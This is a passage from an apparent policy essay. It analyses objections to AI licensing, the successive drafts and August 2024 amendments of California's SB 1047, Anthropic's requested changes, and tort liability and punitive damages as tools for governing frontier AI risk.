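Other scholars doubt that the agency could do its job even if every developer complied. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell find that the comparison with drugs fits badly in several places. A drug is a fixed substance, but a model can change after approval, which makes it hard to say what the regulated product is. Regulators also don't know the range of possible harms well enough to assign probabilities to them. Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a standard history of the FDA, objects to simply copying its system for AI, not to approval itself. *Certified Safe*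 answers some of these objections, for example by testing models again after changes, but its scheme still lacks a full list of safety requirements and reliable tests for them. The paper also lists secret use of a model inside the company as an unsolved problem.

Federal law would also delay licensing. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license models, because the Supreme Court has held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. Even with that authorisation, a new rule would normally spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 180 days open to public comment and up to 90 more days in a second review. These steps can take up to a year, before any court challenge, and frontier models change considerably in that time. Congress could shorten the process, as Mark and Scher urge.

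Guha, Ho and colleagues (2024), a large group of lawyers and computer scientists, examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing would do what their supporters want, and found technical or institutional problems with all four. An earlier policy brief from the project, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), explains some of these problems. Terms such as "dangerous capabilities" have no agreed measure, so two officials applying the same rule could reach different answers, and a single regulator for all of AI would conflict with the many agencies that already regulate particular uses. The brief prefers adverse event reporting and outside audits under government supervision, since these would let the government learn about risks without a large new staff. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* instead argues that a licence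 is insufficient on its own, particularly one limited to the largest models.

### How far each objection reaches

A critic of licensing may not object to a law that lets victims sue, or to one that requires a company to publish its safety plan. The table shows how each objection applies to these alternatives. "Liability" means that a developer pays after harm has occurred, and "disclosure" means published safety plans and incident reports.

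| Objection | Licence | Liability | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior restraint | Applies if the model is speech | Does not apply, though limits on punishing speech remain | Does not apply; the rules on compelled speech do |
| Lost innovation | Applies fully | Applies in part, when firms cannot predict what they will owe | Applies slightly, through the cost of reporting |
| Open models | Applies if the licence covers later versions | Applies strongly if developers answer for other people's changes | Hardly applies, since developers report on their own tests |
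| Capture | Applies fully | Applies weakly, since no agency controls entry | Applies weakly, through influence over what to report |
| Feasibility | Applies fully | Applies in part, since someone must trace the harm and the defendant must be able to pay | Applies in part, since someone must check the reports |

Of the five objections, only prior restraint applies to licensing alone. It is also the least certain, because it depends on an unsettled question about model weights. The open-model objection applies most broadly. A developer that publishes weights may fear a lawsuit over a stranger's modification even more than a refusal by an agency, since the refusal at least comes before the developer has done anything wrong. Thierer's principle, by contrast, gives some support to liability, because it treats the courts as the proper place to deal with harm.

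Disclosure faces the lightest objections in the table, and some critics of licensing wanted it. On 26 June 2023, sixteen days after arguing against licences, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a second article that companies offering generative AI should have to publish transparency reports, because the debate about harm was "happening in a data vacuum".

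## Certification by the developer: SB 1047 from February to July 2024

Under California's first proposal for a frontier-model law, developers would mostly have had to provide information. In September 2023 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 294, an intent bill, which states what the legislature plans to do but contains no rules. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, outlined the plan. Developers of the largest models would tell the state which dangers they tested for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new abilities to a model. A reviewing body would assess these plans and carry out audits as needed, but the outline did not require developers to wait for its approval. Developers who failed to take appropriate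 precautions would face "strong liability".

SB 294 was a thin outline that named no compute threshold and, as the law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294*, did not define "frontier". It never advanced, according to the audit firm BABL AI's *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud* (2023). Even so, it was closer than its successor, SB 1047, to the disclosure law that California enacted in 2025. SB 1047 introduced the duties that critics attacked most fiercely, which were to judge a model's safety in advance and to hold back a dangerous one.

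### A judgement before training

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The opening text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations, and others that would probably score about as well on common benchmarks. Its central term was "hazardous capability". A model had one if it could help to bring about one of four kinds of harm that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without such a model:

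- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million of damage or more
- damage on the same scale by a model acting on its own, in a way that would be a crime for a human
- other threats of comparable severity

The definition included abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring them out.

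The bill required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It could do so if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. The bill described one concrete way to meet this standard, which required the planned model to perform worse on every relevant benchmark than either a model the bill did not cover that plainly lacked such capabilities, or a model that already had a positive determination. This suited a company following a rival, but the company in the lead had nothing to compare its model with.

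A developer that made the determination would send a certificate explaining its basis, signed under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. The developer would then be exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model if it met several conditions. It had to protect the weights against theft, including by skilled and well-funded attackers, and be able to shut the model down promptly. It also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, and give the Division a copy. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. It had to name the tests and results that would provide this assurance, in enough detail for outsiders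 to repeat the tests. Under the strictest condition, the developer had to "refrain from initiating training" if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that somebody, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm.

Under the California Legislature's text of 8 April, a developer would test the finished model after training and try again to make a positive determination. If it made one, it would have to certify its method and results to the Division within 90 days and no later than 30 days after releasing the model. It could therefore release the model before the Division received the results. Without a positive determination, the developer could still release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained. As long as a model had no positive determination, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have to certify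 compliance every year.

Opposition came quickly. On 20 February, *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the bill would "unnecessarily hamper U.S. AI innovation". ITIF's preference for federal rules became a regular theme of the opposition.

### How the exemption came and went

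A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that a developer has to train a model to test it, but the bill required the determination before training. The coalition said this put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" that prevented them from training frontier models at all.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, explains that the bill required a developer to determine whether it could make a positive determination, and that "no" was an acceptable answer. Staff thought most developers would have to answer "no" before training, and would then train under the safeguards listed in the bill.

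The reply is right about the determination but omits the bill's separate duty not to start training if an unreasonable risk remained, which the analysis lists in its summary. A developer that could not make the determination took on more duties, but it was barred from training only if an unreasonable risk remained. The Chamber was therefore right that the bill could block training, but it attributed this to the wrong clause.

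Some supporters had the opposite worry. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had called in 2023 for a pause on training the largest models, wrote that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework" and wanted either the Division or accredited outside auditors to check compliance. Staff agreed that the state might need to rely on independent audits because the subject was technical.

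Two weeks after the hearing, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) was amended. The 16 April version, which had a slightly different title, would "authorize" rather than "require" a developer to determine whether it could make a positive determination. By mid-May the drafters had also renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption", which better described its effect.

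The 5 June text of SB 1047 softened the standard. A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that a model did not have a hazardous capability, where the earlier text had required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. The bill also now specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The same amendments limited the law to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power and dropped the alternative test based on benchmarks. The Senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1.

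Amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed for its hearing on 18 June abolished the exemption. Committee staff found it confusing that developers had to assess a model "before it exists", and they quoted the Chamber's catch-22 argument at length. They also thought the exemption was inconsistent with the rest of the bill, which treated every model above the threshold as risky. The amended bill required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol before training and assess the risks before release. The Chamber had persuaded the committee that the exemption made no sense, but removing it left the Chamber's members with no way to avoid the other duties.

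The committee also rewrote the bans on training and release. It replaced the instruction to refrain from training with a duty to take "other reasonable measures" against unreasonable risks, but it made the release ban firmer. Staff had looked up "refrain" in the Merriam-Webster dictionary and decided that the bill arguably only asked developers to try their best, so the committee changed the wording to say that a developer "shall not" use or release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Senate committee had read the old wording as a prohibition in April, which seems the more natural reading, and the change to "shall not" probably made little legal difference.

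Another amendment closed a loophole in earlier drafts, which exempted "derivative" models from most duties and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. A developer could have avoided those duties by copying its own model onto other machines.

| | 8 April | 5 June | 18 June (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the model before training | "Shall determine" whether a positive determination is possible | "May determine" whether the model is exempt | No exemption |
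| Standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Provide reasonable assurance" that there is none | Protocol gives "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk |
| Training despite unreasonable risk | Developer must "refrain" | Developer must "refrain" | No express ban |
| Release despite unreasonable risk | Developer must "refrain" | Developer must "refrain" | Developer "shall not" release |
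| The Division's guidance | Developer must implement it | Developer must implement it | Developer must consider it |
| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | "As appropriate" | Certificate needed before release from 2028 |

As the table shows, the drafts became weaker in some ways and stronger in others. Industry gained a softer standard, a narrower scope and freedom to begin training, while supporters of outside checks gained an audit requirement.

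The bill cleared another committee on 2 July with further amendments, and the amended text, dated 3 July, went next to the Appropriations Committee. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that the August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" and removed both the penalty of perjury and the Division, so all three were still in the bill in July.

### The Division, the certificate and the fines

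The Frontier Model Division's tasks were modest for what sounds like a licensing agency, though in some drafts it had more influence than they suggest. It would review the certificates every year and publish a summary of its findings. It would publish anonymised versions of the incident reports that developers had to file within 72 hours, advise the Attorney General on possible violations, and charge fees to cover its costs. It would also propose jury instructions so that a jury could compare a developer's protocol with those of similar companies.

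The Division's influence came from its guidance. Until June, the bill would have required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included whatever the Division issued, and their protocols would have had to meet any further criteria the Division stated. The Division could therefore have made the duties much stricter without new legislation. The June amendments removed this power by requiring developers only to consider the guidance, along with standards from other bodies.

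In exchange, the Division would accredit auditors and, from 2027, adjust the compute thresholds, but it could not change the $100 million floor. A new Board of Frontier Models would supervise the Division. It would have five members, one each from industry, academia and the open-source community, and two chosen by the legislature's leaders. None of these drafts allowed the Division to refuse a certificate, order a test or forbid a release.

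Under the June texts, the officer signing the yearly certificate had to describe the harms the model might cause, report the results of the developer's assessment, and estimate the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent those harms. The committee's version also required the officer to explain how they had checked this information, including the materials reviewed and any tests performed. In April, the penalty of perjury applied only to a positive determination made before training. By 5 June, it also applied to the certificates filed after training and annually.

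The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could sue developers. The April text capped fines at 10 per cent of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. The June text based the caps on the cost of computing power alone, so for a model at the $100 million floor they were $10 million and $30 million. A court could impose these fines even if nobody had been hurt (pre-harm enforcement), but it could issue an injunction or order a model deleted only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

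### Whether this was a licence

The Chamber's coalition treated the determination as a permission to train that was impossible to obtain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". Suppose the bill had been in force and a company wanted to spend $150 million on a training run above the threshold, but its engineers could not rule out that the finished model would help an amateur make a pathogen.

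Under the February and April texts, a company that cannot make a positive determination must secure its weights, prepare a shutdown procedure, write a protocol and send a copy to the Division. It then decides for itself whether an unreasonable risk remains. If the model will stay on guarded servers until it has been tested, the company may well conclude that the risk is acceptable, and it can begin training the next day even if the Division hasn't read the protocol.

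If the tests after training show that the model does give useful help with pathogens, the company can add safeguards, such as filters that block such requests. It must then judge whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. If it is, the company may not release the model; otherwise, it can do so without asking anyone.

The bill's text does not support the Chamber's reading, under which the project would have ended at the first step. The bill barred a company from training only if the company itself honestly concluded that the run was too dangerous. The June amendments kept part of that bar. A developer still could not lawfully start training without a protocol that gave reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk.

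The four questions from the 2023 debate give the following answers for the bill as it stood in June:

- **Who decides?** The developer does, through a senior officer who signs for the decision. From 2028 an outside auditor would have to agree.
- **When?** The developer decides before training, when it writes the protocol, and again before release.
- **What happens if the answer is no?** The law forbids release. If the developer goes ahead anyway, the Attorney General can sue.
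- **What follows harm?** The developer must report the incident within 72 hours. A court may award damages to the victims and order the model shut down or deleted.

SB 1047 gave no regulator the power of approval that the scheme in *Certified Safe* relies on. If the Division had never acted on anything developers sent it, a licensing scheme would have blocked every release, but under SB 1047 developers could have carried on as before, and the state would have had to prove a violation in court. Until 2028, then, the committee was right that this was not a licence, and the presumption against prior restraint would have been hard to apply to it.

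SB 1047 was in one way harder on developers than licensing, because it gave them less certainty. A licence is a burden, but a company that holds one knows it may proceed. Under SB 1047, a company that decided its remaining risk was reasonable would learn whether a court agreed only after it had acted, and possibly after a fine of millions of dollars. The Senate committee's staff worried that "reasonable" appeared in so many of the definitions and standards that people would struggle to interpret the bill.

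The spring drafts gave developers one partial protection if they made an honest mistake about a positive determination. A developer still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This protection was removed in June along with the exemption. A cautious company might have held back a model that an agency would have approved, had there been one.

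The audit clause is harder to reconcile with the committee's denial. From 1 January 2028 a developer would have had to "obtain a certificate of compliance" from an accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available. The auditor would have been a private firm, but the state would have accredited it, and an auditor that was slow or refused to sign would have blocked the release just as an agency could. The auditor would have certified compliance with the bill's rules, which is narrower than certifying safety. But one of those rules would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and an auditor probably could not have confirmed compliance with that rule without judging how dangerous the model was.

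This was in most respects a licence to release, issued by private inspectors. The committee proposed it in the same document in which it denied creating a licensing regime, and the denial is true only if "state-sponsored" means that the state itself makes the decision. Brookings's summary of the final version mentions only a yearly audit, which suggests that the bill did not keep the idea in that form for long.

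### Jail for developers

The penalty of perjury prompted the most sensational claims about the bill. Brookings quotes a claim that the Division would have "police powers" to "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the milder claim that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

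The Frontier Model Division could review certificates and advise the Attorney General, but it could not arrest or prosecute anyone. Perjury in California requires a person to state something as true while knowing that it is false. Wiener told Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury". An officer could have committed perjury by knowingly reporting tests that never took place, but not merely because the tests missed something. According to Brookings, prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges because intent is difficult to prove.

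Brookings also reports a more reasonable version of the complaint. An ambitious prosecutor might have threatened a company with a perjury charge, and a charge can do damage even if it ends in acquittal. Executives would also have been signing statements about matters on which experts disagree. The trade associations raised "potential criminal liability" in their letter to the Assembly committee, and every draft up to July did create that potential liability.

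Brookings corrects a related claim, that developers would have to prove that no possible use of their models could cause a catastrophe. By the time a group of Caltech researchers made this objection, the bill required reasonable assurance and expressly did not require certainty. The correction is fair for the bill as it stood in June and July. Critics who had read the spring drafts had a little more reason to make the claim, because the phrase "reasonably exclude the possibility" in those drafts sounds like a requirement to rule something out.

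### The shutdown of open models

The dispute about open models is less one-sided. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, claimed that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI because developers can't switch off models that other people have downloaded. Brookings says it is "more ambiguous" whether this misrepresented the bill, and the bill's drafts suggest that even that judgment is slightly unfair to the critics.

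The February and April versions of the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, and all its copies and derivatives, on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". They defined "person" to include any individual or company. The sponsors presumably meant the developer, but read literally, the words could cover a copy on a stranger's laptop. Brookings therefore overstates the case when it writes that earlier versions had "unambiguously" required developer control. The shutdown duty ended once a model had a positive safety determination, which would have protected clearly harmless open models.

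The June texts narrowed the definition of a shutdown twice. On 5 June the drafters limited it to machines held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. They also excluded models obtained under a licence offered to everyone on the same terms, which is how developers usually publish open models. The Chamber complained that this exclusion was hard to interpret. The simpler version of 18 June defined a shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so a downloaded copy outside the developer's control seemed to be exempt. But the second item was not limited to models the developer controlled, and Li could still point to it. The legislature added that limit only in August.

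The ban on release was more serious for open models than the shutdown requirement. A developer judging whether a model was too dangerous to release had to consider how others could modify it afterwards. Brookings cites evidence that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company whose model was dangerous without its safeguards could perhaps have offered it through its own servers, but would have struggled to justify publishing the weights. Meta, the largest publisher of open models in the United States, objected to the whole bill. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, quotes a Meta vice president as writing that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

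Even the bill's supporters acknowledged that responsibility for later versions of a model was a problem. Under the June amendments, a person who fine-tuned a covered model became its new developer only after using 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the amount needed to train a covered model. Below that threshold, the original developer remained answerable. The Assembly staff who drafted the amendments compared the threshold with leaked figures for GPT-4, which they warned might not be reliable. These put its training data at about 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as many, begins to change a model's behaviour. Staff doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of its model across so wide a range of changes, and they left the Division to adjust the threshold from 2027.

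## Reasonable care and liability for harm: SB 1047's amendments of August 2024

Under the SB 1047 text of 3 July 2024, the Attorney General could seek a fine from a developer with a poor safety protocol even if its model had never caused harm. In mid-August the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee with amendments that limited fines on developers to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. The amendments moved the bill closer to the usual American treatment of risky conduct, in which people may act without prior approval but must pay for the damage they cause.

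### Liability and permission

A tort is a wrongful act that injures another person or damages their property, and a court can order the wrongdoer to pay compensation. Most tort claims allege negligence. The injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, and that this failure caused the injury. A driver who skids on ice at a sensible speed and hits someone has not been negligent.

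Strict liability applies regardless of how much care someone took. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and another who keeps a pet tiger. Both must compensate anyone they injure, because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous.

A civil penalty is a fine that a court imposes at the request of a public official. The legislature sets the maximum, the money usually goes to the state, and a court can impose the penalty even if there is no victim.

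Liability lets a company act without first persuading an official, as a licence would require, and leaves the victim or the state to persuade a court after an injury. A company that expects to pay for accidents still has a reason to prevent them, but that reason is weaker if the company doubts that victims would sue and win, or if it would not have the money to pay.

Tort law already applied to AI developers before SB 1047. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "America's current default governance mechanism for frontier AI development". The bill could build on tort law by spelling out what a careful developer does and giving the state its own power to sue.

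### The amendments

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that the drafters replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

The August amendments shifted the standard from how confident a company could be in the outcome to how it conducted itself, which matters when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company runs every known test of whether its model helps people make pathogens, and the results are ambiguous. Under the July text, its protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk, and an honest company might have been unable to say that. Under the August text, the protocol had to describe what a reasonably careful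 developer would do.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), listed four factors for courts to consider in judging reasonable care: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors' protocols were no better.

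The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and gave three of its tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. The agency would update the compute thresholds, issue guidance that developers would have to consider but not necessarily follow, and write binding rules for auditors. The Board of Frontier Models, which would have to approve all three, grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

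The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury from the yearly statement of compliance. Senior officers would still sign the statement, now addressed to the Attorney General, and existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still apply to it.

The California Legislature's July text allowed fines without harm but let courts issue injunctions only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat. The August text limited fines on developers to those two situations and dropped the condition on injunctions. According to Calvin, the bill did not need to repeat the restriction because California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That may be right, but the change left the limit to judges.

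The August amendments removed the Division and required developers to publish their safety protocols, which under the July version would have gone only to the state, along with their audit reports. Developers could redact only what they reasonably needed to withhold to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information, and the Attorney General could request the full versions. Publication was added partly as a substitute for a regulator, and it became the central requirement of the law California enacted a year later.

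The drafters also responded to the complaint that developers cannot specify tests for a model that doesn't exist yet. The amended bill required developers to identify a testing procedure in a protocol written before training, and to record the specific tests and results before release.

For open models, the main change was a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning somebody else's model would have no duties under the bill, and no agency could lower the figure. The definition of a derivative used the same minimum. Read literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for $2.50 to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. This was probably a drafting error, and the original developer's protocol still had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications. The developer could also still be responsible if its own model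 had "materially enabled" the harm.

### Anthropic's requests

On 23 July, three weeks before the amendments, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks. The company declined to support the bill as it stood but offered support if the legislature made a long list of changes (Anthropic, 2024).

Anthropic's main argument was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. The company had spent months writing its own safety policy, with its chief executive taking part, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It argued that a state agency with no experience of building such models would probably do worse, and that fines would then force companies to follow the agency's mistaken rules. Anthropic proposed that the state require each large developer to publish a safety plan, let the developer decide its content, and punish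 only those who failed to publish or lied. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist had caused the catastrophe.

In its letter, Anthropic defended that last step by contrasting a model with a laptop. A court would not blame the maker of a laptop on which a terrorist planned an attack, because the maker could not have prevented it. Developers can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought they owed the public a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. This is a direct answer to Jeremy Howard's comparison of a model with a pen, but it is weaker for open models, because users can remove that training.

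The table compares the requests in the letter with the bill the legislature passed.

| Request of 23 July | Bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Partly met: fines on developers need harm or imminent danger, but injunctions cover any breach |
| Make the quality of the plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Met |
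| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| Drop the rule that prices must be uniform and public | Met |
| Drop all mention of perjury | Met |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the Division | Met, with a copy to the Attorney General |
| Let outsiders test a model before the developer has finished its own tests | Met in effect: the rules on use exempt reasonable evaluation |
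| Expect less precision in tests described before training | Partly met: details are due before release, but others must be able to repeat the tests |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly met: $10 million, without the 10 per cent alternative |
| Replace deletion of weights with secure storage of a few copies | Partly met: the bill no longer names deletion, but does not rule it out |
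| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud providers | Not met |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections and leave out contractors | Mostly not met: contractors got lighter duties |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm and exclude lawful military operations | Not met, although duties give way where they conflict with a federal contract |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Not met |

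Six of these 14 requests succeeded, four succeeded in part, and four mostly or wholly failed. The successes included most of the structural changes, and the failures largely concerned day-to-day administration. On one point the legislature conceded more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic was willing to let the state act against a company that published no plan, but under the final text the state could fine such a company only if that failure caused harm or an imminent danger.

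In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and judged that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic's remaining worry was that pre-harm enforcement might return by other routes, because the Attorney General could seek an injunction over any part of the bill, and auditors would have to measure compliance with every requirement, including the vague ones about reasonable care, under rules set by the agency.

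The company had a stake in the bill because it already had a safety policy of the kind the bill would require, so the duty would have cost it less than it would have cost competitors without one. That does not make its argument about uncertain precautions wrong, but the argument is in tension with its own proposal. If best practice is too unsettled for an agency to write down, a jury will also struggle to decide whether a company's plan "falls short of best practices". The best reply is that a court has evidence an agency lacks because it knows what went wrong, though that hindsight can also make an ordinary decision look careless.

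Wiener told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. On 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, but wrote that there were still "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

### Duties before harm

The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August and the Senate the next day. The bill still contained much more than liability rules.

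Before training, a developer still had to secure its model, be able to shut it down, and follow a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe when the developer would shut the model down and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer also still had to report incidents.

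The ban on release also survived, but one change narrowed it and another widened it. The July text forbade release if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final text replaced this with "will cause or materially enable", which is harder for the state to prove. But the July ban covered only commercial and public use, whereas the final one covered any use beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. It would therefore have applied to a company that kept a dangerous model to itself and used it to write software, which partly addresses the problem of secret internal use that *Certified Safe* had left open.

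The change to a reasonable care standard did not extend to the ban, the bill's most important prohibition. A developer could have tested thoroughly, released a model in good faith, and still have broken the law if a court later found the risk unreasonable. However, a court would probably have treated careful testing as evidence that the risk was reasonable.

The drafters kept the July text's yearly outside audits but moved the start from 2028 to 2026. By July they had already dropped the June proposal that an auditor must certify a model before it came out, so auditors could not block a model's release. The agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors, so the first year's audits might have taken place without them.

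Some of these duties existed mainly to make liability enforceable. Developers had to take reasonable care that others could trace a model's actions, and any critical harm resulting from them, back to the model. They had to keep the protocol, the test results and the audit reports while the model was in public use and for five years afterwards. Without such records, a plaintiff would have struggled to show what the developer knew when it released the model.

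### Fines for a model that cost $150 million

The final text kept the June penalty caps of 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 per cent for a later one, with that cost calculated at average cloud prices. If a company trained a covered model with $150 million of computing power and released it in 2026 without running the tests in its own protocol, the caps would be $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one.

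Under the August amendments, a company that skips required tests owes no civil penalty if nobody is hurt and there is no imminent danger, though the Attorney General can still ask a court to order the tests. Under the July text, skipping them in 2026 or later could have led to a penalty of up to $15 million.

Suppose criminals use the model to attack a water system and do $600 million of damage. The Attorney General must prove that the company's violation caused the harm, not just that the model was involved. If the tests the company skipped would have revealed the danger and led it to block such requests, the state has a good case. If the company's only violation was publishing its protocol late, the state probably does not. A successful case brings a penalty of at most $15 million, which is 2.5 per cent of the damage.

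Harm to any person or property could have led to the penalty, even without a catastrophe, so the same $15 million cap would have applied to a violation that caused $200,000 of damage. A court could have set a lower figure, but the cap was based on the cost of training the model and did not rise with the damage.

The deterrent against large disasters would have been damages. The Attorney General could also have sought monetary damages and, under California's existing rules, punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish the defendant. The bill preserved other laws, so victims could still have brought their own negligence claims. It barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability to customers, and required courts to disregard a corporate structure that a group had deliberately and unreasonably designed to avoid liability.

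Companies that rent out computing power could be fined up to $50,000 for a first failure to check their customers' identities, even if no one had been harmed.

### The case for relying on liability

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should be the main way to govern AI because it deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers take risks at other people's expense. Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had described tort law as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived. Anderljung had led the 2023 paper on standards and registration for frontier models.

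Weil's argument for liability is strongest where experts disagree. A licensing agency has to decide how much risk is acceptable before it can approve anything. In a later article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil points out that a court need only decide who should pay for an injury that has already occurred, so the cost to a developer rises with the harm it does. A company that believes the dangers are imaginary can ignore them at its own financial risk. Anthropic made the same point about "honest skeptics" of catastrophic risk in its July letter. Liability also draws on the companies' knowledge, since their engineers understand a new model better than any official.

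Investors who opposed regulation of development also favoured the courts, but wanted them to pursue people who misuse AI rather than developers. In *A guide to crafting a liability regime*, Andreessen Horowitz prefers applying existing law to harmful uses of AI over regulating how companies build it, partly to spare start-ups the cost of audits and disclosures. A rule that pursued only the misuser would largely shield the firm's own start-ups from liability. If the misuser is a terrorist who has died or cannot pay, the victims get nothing under such a rule, and the developer has little reason to take precautions.

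Supporters of developer liability disagree about whether a victim should have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main rule because it is general and flexible enough to fit a new technology. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that strict liability is defended partly because it is more predictable and leads to less litigation. It is also defended as fair, because someone who creates far more risk than the people around him should pay for the harm that results. SB 1047 used negligence, with the state's own list of factors. Under strict liability, courts would not have had to decide what a careful developer does, but the burden would have been heaviest for publishers of open models, who cannot control how others use their files.

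### Harm that nobody can pay for

Liability can't make a company pay more than it owns. If a developer has $200 million and its model does $600 million of damage, the victims bear the remaining $400 million, and the developer has no financial reason to prevent that part of the harm. SB 1047's $100 million threshold excluded the poorest firms, but it was based on spending on computing, and a company that has just spent that much may have little left. The bill also did not require insurance.

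The same problem affects the largest companies if the harm is large enough. Weil's example in *Noema* is an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation on that scale would bankrupt any developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so further increases in the danger would not affect the company's finances. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from cases like this.

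He proposes that courts award punitive damages for the large risk when a smaller, related accident happens. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, and that a court values each life at $10 million. The expected harm is $1 billion. If a smaller accident that exposes the same danger has a one in ten chance of happening, punitive damages of $10 billion for that accident would give the developer an expected liability of $1 billion before release, equal to the expected harm.

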